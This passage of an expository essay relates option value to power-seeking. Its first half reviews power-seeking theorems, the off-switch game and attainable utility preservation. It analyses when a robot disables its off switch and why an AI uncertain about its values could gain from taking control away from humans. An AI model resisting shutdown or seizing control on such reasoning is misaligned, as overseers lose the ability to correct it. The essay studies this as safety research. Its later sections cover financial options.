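Gallow does find a bias towards acts that bring more choices later, at least if Sia can bind herself to a plan. For example, in a game with ten prizes, one a day, she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If she must take one, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting, so there is a 90% chance she waits on the first day. He doesn't regard this as seeking power in any ordinary sense, because the prizes needn't include money, safety or influence over anyone.

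Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about a choice between two positions, but they describe outcomes differently. In Gallow's preferred models, an outcome includes which act Sia took, and she may care about that. This means no two acts lead to the same outcome, so one position can never include everything that another offers, and Tarsney's result about inclusion doesn't apply. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power-seeking than to like it, so the tendency he describes may still hold on balance.

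Thorstad argues that the theorems show only that some agents have some reason to keep options open or avoid shutdown. To show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity, an argument would also have to show that they will pursue power to that extreme. He gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

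He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. If most rearrangements of a good reward function are bad, designers shouldn't pick a reward function at random, but nobody proposes that they should. He thinks it odd to model a system clever enough to overpower humanity as a simple reward maximiser that can't understand, or doesn't care, why doing so would be wrong.

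Tarsney concedes most of this. He says he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, though he thinks even a 50% chance of a superintelligent system seeking power would be enough to worry about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) addresses the charge of oversimplified agents by extending the theorems from perfect optimisers to a wide range of decision-making methods. Turner also proves that the tendency gets stronger as the amount of power at stake increases. This result is about how much more one position offers than another, and doesn't involve an agent's doubts about its own goal.

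### A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an AI system that is unsure of its own goal. A robot wants whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action that is worth U to her, and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
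- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the human knows U and always chooses correctly. She lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is the average payoff of a call option with a strike of 0. Without her help, the robot would have to act or switch itself off using only its average estimate, which is worth the larger of E[U] and 0. Its gain from waiting is therefore

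E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is an option value as defined earlier, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

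If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve centred on 0, the gain is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, as it is for a call option whose strike equals the average price. The gain is smaller if the robot already leans one way, just as the option value was smaller for an agent with a clear favourite.

So the robot's uncertainty about its goal acts like volatility. But the human holds the call option, and the robot gains because it shares her interests. Disabling its off switch would in effect commit the robot, and the less sure it is about its goal, the more it loses by committing.

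Waiting is better for the robot than choosing for itself only if the human's choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth the average of U multiplied by the probability that she doesn't press it, which is never more than the robot could get by choosing for itself. The same is true of a random shutdown from another cause, such as lightning.

The robot also has to be able to learn from someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in a Markov decision process, an agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average one. Making such an agent less sure of its goal, without changing the average, would not change its behaviour.

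### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth −10 with probability q and +10 otherwise, where q is at most one half, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability m. The robot gains 10(q − m) by waiting. The derivation is the same as for the break-even case in the previous section, except that the human's errors replace a later self's opposed goals.

| Chance that the action is bad (q) | Human never wrong | Human wrong 5% of the time | Human wrong 20% of the time |
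|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

The robot should wait for the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain of its goal should never wait for a human who might be mistaken. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

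People are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the chance of an error shrink as U moves away from 0. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to allow better actions. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

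*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a similar human, who struggles to tell apart two options that are close in value. She lets the robot act with probability N(U/s), where N is the bell-curve probability from the Black-Scholes formula and s measures how poor her judgement is. If s is 10, she correctly allows an action worth 10 about 84% of the time. The table shows the results of the gain formula for this human when μ is 10.

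| Robot's standard deviation (σ) | Perfect judgement (s = 0) | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | −1.26 | −2.71 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.20 | −1.66 |
| 20 | 3.96 | 3.18 | 1.68 |

In every column, a robot that is less sure of its goal has more reason to wait. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that when the human is like this, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

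In their model the robot learns about that utility from her past choices. In one example it sees which of two amounts of butter a person prefers in a risotto, and estimates from several such comparisons how much she would like any amount. This makes it difficult to rely on uncertainty for safety, because σ falls as the robot learns what she wants. At some point it will do better by ignoring her mistakes. If it has learned correctly, this is harmless, but a robot that has become confident of the wrong goal will also ignore her.

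*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the balance between the two kinds of error. Benavoli and colleagues criticise a version of the game in which an irrational human always picks the worse option. Waiting for such a person would be worth E[min(U, 0)], which is concave in U, so greater uncertainty would give the robot more reason to disable the switch.

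Designers can make a robot too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true reliability of that indication. Making it less certain strengthened its reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

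### Who will learn the goal

The robot defers in the off-switch game because the human is its only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. If the robot could learn U another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The next table shows how much this matters. The action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and whoever decides makes the best choice they can with what they know.

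| Who learns U before the decision | Worth to the robot if it decides | Worth to the robot if the human decides |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the human | 0 | 5 |
| Only the robot | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The robot starts out equally unsure of its goal in every row. More uncertainty would give it a stronger reason to leave the decision to the human in the second row, but a stronger reason to decide for itself in the third. If the stakes doubled to +20 or −20, each 5 in the table would become 10.

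The third row could apply to an AI system that expects to receive its instructions later. Turner's thesis describes a two-player game in which the AI doesn't know its objective at first and the human tells it later. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its average performance over all the objectives it might receive.

In this game, the agent itself averages over the reward functions. Suppose the AI has to choose between the dead end and the state with two lasting choices before it learns which rewards apply. If the possible rewards are uniform within a distance h of 1/2, the state with two choices is worth h/3 more per step to the AI, leaving out the reward for the starting state. The AI would therefore give up as much as h/3 of reward per step to be in that state, and more if the spread were wider. The formula is the same as for POWER, but here it describes the agent's own reason to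 prefer the state with two choices.

An AI system can be safer if it keeps its options open for later instructions. Turner gives the example of a factory robot that has a badly specified reward function and might break expensive equipment before anyone can correct it. His method for preventing this, attainable utility preservation, rewards the agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks.

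Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agents avoided side effects and kept options open, and in the complex environments they performed no worse at their task. The method worked even when the other tasks were random and contained no information about what the designers wanted.

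The penalty applies to any change in the agent's abilities, so it discourages gaining power as well as destroying options. An agent that kept options open only because it was unsure of its instructions would have no reason to avoid gaining power. The experiments also don't show whether uncertainty alone makes an agent cautious, since Turner built the penalty into the agents.

### Whether an uncertain AI would keep options open for everyone

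Some writers on internet forums are more hopeful. They argue that an advanced AI system can't predict what it will value in the distant future, so it has good reason to keep as many futures open as possible. They conclude that it should avoid irreversible actions and coercion, and preserve human beings, who keep producing new ideas and ways of life. On this view, nobody would have to give the AI the right values, because uncertainty about its values would be enough.

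The first step is sound if the AI will learn what it values before it has to choose. The argument then moves from options the AI can use to options people can use, and option value doesn't support that move.

Suppose the AI will turn out to want either outcome P or outcome Q, with equal chance. The one it wants will be worth 10 + s and the other 10 − s. If the AI controls the choice, it gets 10 + s. If humans choose for reasons of their own, they pick the outcome the AI wants half the time, which is worth 10 on average. Control is therefore worth s more to the AI than leaving the choice to humans. The less sure it is of its future values, the larger s is, and the stronger its reason to take control.

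More generally, if humans have probability r of picking the outcome the AI will want, control is worth 2(1 − r)s more to the AI. This extra value is zero only if humans are certain to choose what the AI would have chosen. The off-switch game gives a better result because it also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what the human wants and that the human knows more about what she wants than the robot does. Without these assumptions, an AI system that is uncertain about its values has no reason, on account of that uncertainty, to leave power with anyone else.

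The AI might still value humans as a source of discoveries that it couldn't make alone. But new options don't always become more valuable as uncertainty grows, as in the example of the diner's chicken. An AI could also keep people alive and inventive without letting them refuse its plans. Defenders of the claim accept that this protection would weaken if humans began to rule out more possible futures than they opened up.

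The claim also assumes that the AI will let its goals change. As the previous section explained, an AI that judges the future by its present goals has reason to keep them from changing. If it did, it would no longer be uncertain about what it will want.

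## Where flexible power carries losses its holder cannot refuse

The buyer of a call can lose at most the premium, because the contract lets them decline to buy when the asset's price is below the strike. Power rarely comes with that protection. A landowner owes tax on empty land, and a government may have to defend a province that costs more than it brings in. Whether uncertainty makes power more valuable therefore depends on how much of the losses the holder has to bear.

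### Bearing a share of the losses

Suppose a position brings its holder x when x is positive, and costs the holder a share L of the loss when x is negative. If x is equally likely to be s or −s, the position is worth

s/2 − Ls/2 = s(1 − L)/2.

| Share of losses the holder bears (L) | Worth at a spread of 10 | Worth at a spread of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
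| 1.5 | −2.5 | −7.5 |

When L is 0, the position is a call option. When L is 1, it is a forward contract, and spread does not affect its value. When L is above 1, the holder loses more from a bad outcome than they gain from an equally large good one, so a wider spread lowers the position's value. The model is only an illustration, since a real position is unlikely to have one fixed L.

The volatility rule requires a convex payoff, but it doesn't require a limit on losses. In this model the payoff's slope is L below zero and 1 above it, so the payoff is convex whenever L is at most 1. With L at 0.5, the holder can lose any amount if s is large enough, but a wider spread still helps because gains grow twice as fast as losses.

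A limit on losses isn't enough to make value rise with uncertainty either. Suppose a contract pays the same as a call with a strike of 100, but never more than 20. If the asset is certain to end at 120, the contract pays 20. If the asset is equally likely to end at 100 or 140, the contract pays 0 or 20, which averages 10. The holder can never receive less than zero, but the spread halves the contract's value.

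### Upkeep and duties

Suppose the holder bears none of the losses but has to pay c before learning x to keep the position. The position is worth s/2 − c on average, so it is worth holding only if s is greater than 2c. With an upkeep of 5, a position with a spread of 8 loses 1 on average, and one with a spread of 30 gains 10. If the holder also bears half of any loss, the spread has to be above 20 to cover the same upkeep.

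A fixed upkeep lowers the payoff equally in every state, so the payoff stays convex and more spread still adds value. But upkeep may grow with the spread, as when a country with more at stake in a region needs a larger army there. If upkeep is 0.6s, the position is worth −0.1s, and a wider spread lowers its value further.

Duties attached to a power can force its holder to accept losses that an option holder would decline. Suppose a company has the sole right to run a town's buses, which earn 30 in a good year and lose 30 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If the company can suspend the service in bad years, the right is worth 15 a year on average. If its contract requires it to keep the buses running, the right is worth nothing. If it must also pay a fine of 15 in bad years, because it can't afford enough drivers to run on time, the right is worth −7.5.

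Some duties arise simply from having an ability. A doctor on a plane may have to treat a sick passenger and take the blame if the treatment goes wrong, but nobody expects this of a passenger without medical training.

### Bad outcomes that end the position

A bad outcome can also make the holder lose the position itself. Suppose an asset is worth 100, the interest rate is zero, and someone has the right to buy the asset for 80 in a year. The right lapses if the price falls to 90 at any time before then. We can value this right in three steps.

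1. If the right survives, the price is above 90 at the end, so the holder always buys. Until it lapses, the right is therefore equivalent to a forward contract at 80, which is worth 20 today.
2. If the price touches 90, the holder loses a forward contract that is worth 10 at that moment.
3. The right is therefore worth 20 minus 10 times the market probability that the price touches 90.

Higher volatility makes the price more likely to touch 90, so it always lowers the value of this right. The table compares the right with an ordinary call in the Black-Scholes model.

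| Volatility | Ordinary call with a strike of 80 | Same right, lapsing at a price of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.04 | 16.92 |
| 20% | 21.19 | 13.70 |
| 40% | 26.39 | 11.68 |

Bliss describes a more complicated pattern for options of this type. When the underlying asset's price is close to the level at which the option lapses, more volatility lowers the option's value. When the price is further away, more volatility can raise the value up to a point and then lower it.

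An agent that can lose its position after a single bad outcome faces a similar risk. Even if the outcome does the agent no direct harm, the agent loses all the choices it would have had later.

### Rivals who attack because the holder is powerful

Power can also provoke other people. Suppose a holder bears none of the losses, and all the holder's gains come from a rival. The rival expects to lose s/2, where s is the spread, and would lose 10 by destroying the position. If s is below 20, the rival loses less by tolerating the position. The position's value therefore rises with s until it reaches 10, and falls to zero once s is above 20 and the rival attacks.

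The seller of a financial option also loses what the holder gains. But the seller agreed to this in exchange for a premium, and the contract prevents them from backing out.

A rival may attack a holder who means no harm. Suppose the rival would lose 100 to a hostile holder, and attacking still means a loss of 10. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance that the holder is hostile is above 10%. This danger comes from the rival's uncertainty about the holder's goals, and it exists even if the holder is completely sure that its own goals are peaceful. The rival would do better to wait and find out what the holder wants, unless the holder will soon be too strong to attack.

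*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side may strike first because it fears the other will.

Power doesn't always create rivals. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has a reason to take power from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can then secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

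### Winning a bargain by having fewer options

In some negotiations, extra options are a disadvantage even if they take no money or effort to keep. Schelling had written that "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and he recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that this idea came to him in graduate school.

Suppose a house is worth 200 to its owner and 300 to a buyer, and both know this. If they split the difference, the price is 250. Now suppose the owner first signs a contract that imposes a huge penalty on her if she sells for less than 290. The buyer must then pay 290 or walk away, and paying leaves him 10 better off. The owner gains 40 by giving up every price below 290. She binds herself to change what someone else will do, whereas Odysseus bound himself to guard against his own later wishes.

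This doesn't contradict the theorem that a larger menu is never worse for an agent who will choose the best item. The theorem assumes that the available outcomes don't depend on what else is on the menu. Here, the buyer offers less if he knows that the owner could accept less.

Uncertainty makes this tactic less effective. Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be any amount between 200 and 400, and only the buyer knows it. The average is still 300. The owner's best fixed price is 300, which the buyer accepts half the time, so her average gain is 50. If she stays flexible and they split the difference between their valuations, her average gain is also 50. Binding herself to a price could bring her nearly 100 when she knew his valuation.

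Binding oneself is also dangerous if the other side does the same. If the owner can't accept less than 290 and the buyer has bound himself to pay no more than 210, neither gets anything.

### Risking a loss to reach a stronger position

An agent may also face losses while seeking power. Tarsney describes an agent that can either accept a weak position or take a gamble. The gamble leads to a bad outcome with probability p and to a stronger position otherwise.

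Suppose the weak position is worth 0, the stronger position is worth V, and the bad outcome is worth −30 and has probability p. The gamble is then worth (1 − p)V − 30p, so the agent should take it if p is below V/(V + 30). The values of V in the table come from the loss-share model.

| Share of losses in the stronger position (L) | Largest acceptable risk at a spread of 20 | Largest acceptable risk at a spread of 60 |
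|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

If the stronger position carries few losses and the bad outcome stays at −30, an agent facing more uncertainty will accept a greater risk to reach that position. If the bad outcome is instead always −1.5 times the spread, the largest acceptable risk with L at 0 is 25% at every spread.

Tarsney's simplest definition of power fits the case where L is 0, because the stronger position still offers everything the weaker one did. He acknowledges that real choices rarely work this way, since most close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, seeking power typically rules out a quiet private life, so a head of state who would prefer that life when things go badly may no longer be able to have it.

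### Aims with a threshold or a limit

So far, every extra unit has been worth the same to the agent. But some aims require a minimum amount, and for others, extra units stop helping once the agent has enough. A traveller crossing a desert might need 100 litres of fuel to reach the other side. Someone filling a 100-litre tank benefits from every litre up to 100 and from none after that.

| Expected supply | Equally likely supplies | Traveller's chance of crossing | Average amount in the tank |
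|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 or 130 | 100% | 100 |
| 120 | 90 or 150 | 50% | 95 |
| 80 | 70 or 90 | 0% | 80 |
| 80 | 50 or 110 | 50% | 75 |

A traveller who expects 120 litres is certain to cross if the spread is 10, but crosses only half the time if it is 30. One who expects 80 litres benefits from the same increase in spread, because crossing takes more than the expected supply. For a person filling a tank, the amount in the tank is 100 minus the payoff of a put with a strike of 100. That amount is a concave function of the supply, so the person never benefits from more spread.

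A wider spread can make an agent worse off while making a choice more valuable. Suppose the traveller who expects 120 litres can see what two independent suppliers have before choosing one. With a spread of 10, either supplier is sure to have enough, so the second adds nothing. With a spread of 30, each supplier has a 50% chance of having enough, and the chance that at least one does is 75%. The option value rises from 0 to 25 percentage points, but the traveller's chance of crossing, even with both suppliers, falls from 100% to 75%.

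A digital option, a financial contract with the traveller's kind of payoff, pays a fixed amount if the asset ends above a threshold and nothing otherwise. If the threshold is above the average price, and that average stays the same, the chance of payment first rises with volatility and then falls towards zero. In *Volatility and Option Prices*, Dashmiz and Ghoddusi (2019) asked groups of economists, mathematicians and statisticians what happens to the chance of payment when volatility rises and the average price stays the same, and almost everyone said that it goes up.

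The table shows the chance of payment after one year in a lognormal model with an average price of 100.

| Volatility | Chance of ending above 110 | Chance of ending above 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 84% |
| 20% | 28% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% | 53% |
| 100% | 28% | 35% |
| 200% | 15% | 17% |

The price can't fall below zero, so at very high volatilities a few enormous gains keep the average at 100 while most outcomes are close to zero. An ordinary call benefits from those gains, but a digital option pays a fixed amount however high the price goes.

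In a preliminary draft, Dashmiz and Ghoddusi mistakenly claim that the chance of payment always rises with volatility if the threshold is below the starting price. The last column shows that the chance falls. Their result for thresholds above the average price is still correct.

### Risk aversion

The volatility rule still holds for a risk-averse agent, whose utility function is concave, if we measure outcomes in utility. But the rule requires the average outcome to stay the same, and a wider spread of possible wealth around the same average lowers the agent's average utility, so it doesn't meet that condition.

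Suppose someone has 100 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. An equal chance of ending up with either of two levels of wealth is then worth as much to them as a sure amount equal to the square root of the two levels multiplied together. The table applies this to two positions from the loss-share model, one where the holder bears no losses and one where they bear half.

| Spread | Sure amount worth as much, L = 0 | Average wealth, L = 0.5 | Sure amount worth as much, L = 0.5 |
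|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 111.8 | 106.3 | 104.6 |
| 50 | 122.5 | 112.5 | 106.1 |
| 100 | 141.4 | 125 | 100 |
| 150 | 158.1 | 137.5 | 79.1 |

A wider spread always helps a holder who can refuse every loss, because it improves the good outcome and leaves the bad one unchanged. If the holder bears half the losses, a wider spread helps only up to 50. At a spread of 100, the holder is no better off with the position than without it, even though it raises average wealth by 25. So a risk-averse holder, unlike a risk-neutral one, needs the limit on losses for a wider spread to always help.

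Even a true option can become less valuable to a risk-averse holder as the spread of possible prices grows. In the earlier example of a call with a strike of 100, changing the possible prices from 150 or 170 to 140 or 180 left the average payoff unchanged, but a risk-averse holder would rather receive 50 or 70 than 40 or 80.

### Who bears the losses that the holder avoids

Every payment to an option's holder comes from its seller, or writer, so the writer loses whatever the holder gains from a wider spread of prices. Writers can charge a higher premium for this risk, or protect themselves by owning some of the asset, as the trader in Duffie's example did with half a share. People subject to someone else's power often can't be compensated for the risk or protect themselves from it.

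Limited liability gives shareholders a similar advantage over lenders. In the earlier example, a company that owes 100 and has assets worth 90 or 110 leaves its shareholders with 5 on average and its lenders with 95. Shareholders may even gain from a project that destroys value. If the project changes the possible asset values to 60 or 130, the average value falls from 100 to 95, but the shareholders' average rises to 15 while the lenders' falls to 80.

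Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, study the costs of such conflicts of interest, which they call agency costs, and ask who bears them. If the lenders don't foresee the switch, they lose 15. If they do foresee it, they will lend only 80 in return for the promise of 100. The owners then receive 80 now and 15 later on average, a total of 95. If they could have convinced the lenders that they would stay with the safer business, they would have received 95 now and 5 later, a total of 100. The owners therefore bear the loss of 5, and would benefit from a loan agreement that barred them from the riskier project.

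Bliss thinks people easily overstate shareholders' appetite for risk, because shareholders also want the firm to survive and earn future profits. He cites a 1993 model by Ritchken and colleagues in which an insolvent bank loses its charter, the licence to operate.

Suppose a bank owes 100, and its charter is worth 30 to the shareholders if the bank can repay. The table shows the average value of the shares and the charter together.

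| Average value of the bank's assets | Assets vary by 10 either way | Assets vary by 30 either way |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 |

The healthy bank's shareholders lose from the extra risk. Their shares gain 5, but they now lose the charter half the time, which costs them 15. The failing bank's shareholders gain from the risk because they have nothing left to lose.

Bliss also describes a model by Merton in which inspectors arrive at random and close any bank that can't cover its debts. As a bank approaches insolvency, its shareholders want less risk. If its assets have already fallen too low to cover its debts, they want a lot of risk, hoping the bank will recover before the next inspection.

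### Why option pay doesn't always make managers take risks

Companies often pay managers partly in options to make them less cautious. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, showed that options can instead make managers more cautious. In her model, a risk-averse manager holds a call option on the assets they control and chooses at every moment how much risk to take.

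If the assets are far below the strike price, the manager gambles, because a further loss costs them nothing and only a large gain would make the option pay. As the assets approach zero, the volatility the manager chooses grows without limit.

If the option is likely to pay, the manager may take less risk than they would with their own money. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture slides on the model, explains that the option magnifies the manager's exposure to the assets, which the manager offsets by making the assets safer. For some standard kinds of risk aversion, a manager given more options reduces volatility further.

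Suppose a fund manager receives a share α of the fund's profits above a fixed benchmark P. The evaluation date is close, and the fund's value X is above the benchmark. The manager also has K in safe assets and, like many investors in economic models, wants to keep a fixed share m of total wealth at risk.

1. The manager's total wealth is α(X − P) + K, so they want m times that amount at risk.
2. Each unit that the fund puts at risk exposes the manager to only α units.
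3. The fund should therefore put m(X − P + K/α) at risk, which is m(X − P + K/α)/X as a share of its value.

Suppose the fund is worth 150, the benchmark is 100, and the manager has 20 in safe assets. If the manager receives 10% of the profits, they risk 1.67 times as large a share of the fund as they would of their own money. If they receive 20%, the two shares are equal. If they receive 40%, the share of the fund they risk is only two thirds of the share they would risk of their own money.

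The manager must also be unable to hedge the option. Otherwise they could in effect sell it, and would make the assets as volatile as possible to raise its price.

Stephen Ross, in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004), concluded more generally that no pay scheme makes every risk-averse manager more willing to take risks. A convex scheme encourages risk-taking, but it can also make the manager's wealth more sensitive to the share price, or change the manager's wealth and so how much a loss would hurt. The overall effect depends on the manager's utility function.

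Hjortshøj (2007), in *Managerial Risk-Shifting Incentives of Option-Based Compensation*, tested these ideas on options that Danish companies granted between 1996 and 2004. These options were useful to study because their strikes varied widely, while American companies nearly always set the strike at the current share price. Share prices became more volatile after the grants because companies made riskier investments and borrowed more. But options that were deep in the money, with a strike far below the share price, reduced risk-taking.

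The reduction began only at much lower strikes than Hjortshøj's model had predicted. He suggests this may be because options made up about a third as large a share of executives' pay in Denmark as in the United States, so Danish managers had less to lose. The evidence also compares companies before and after they granted options, and some may have granted them when they did because they were already planning riskier investments.
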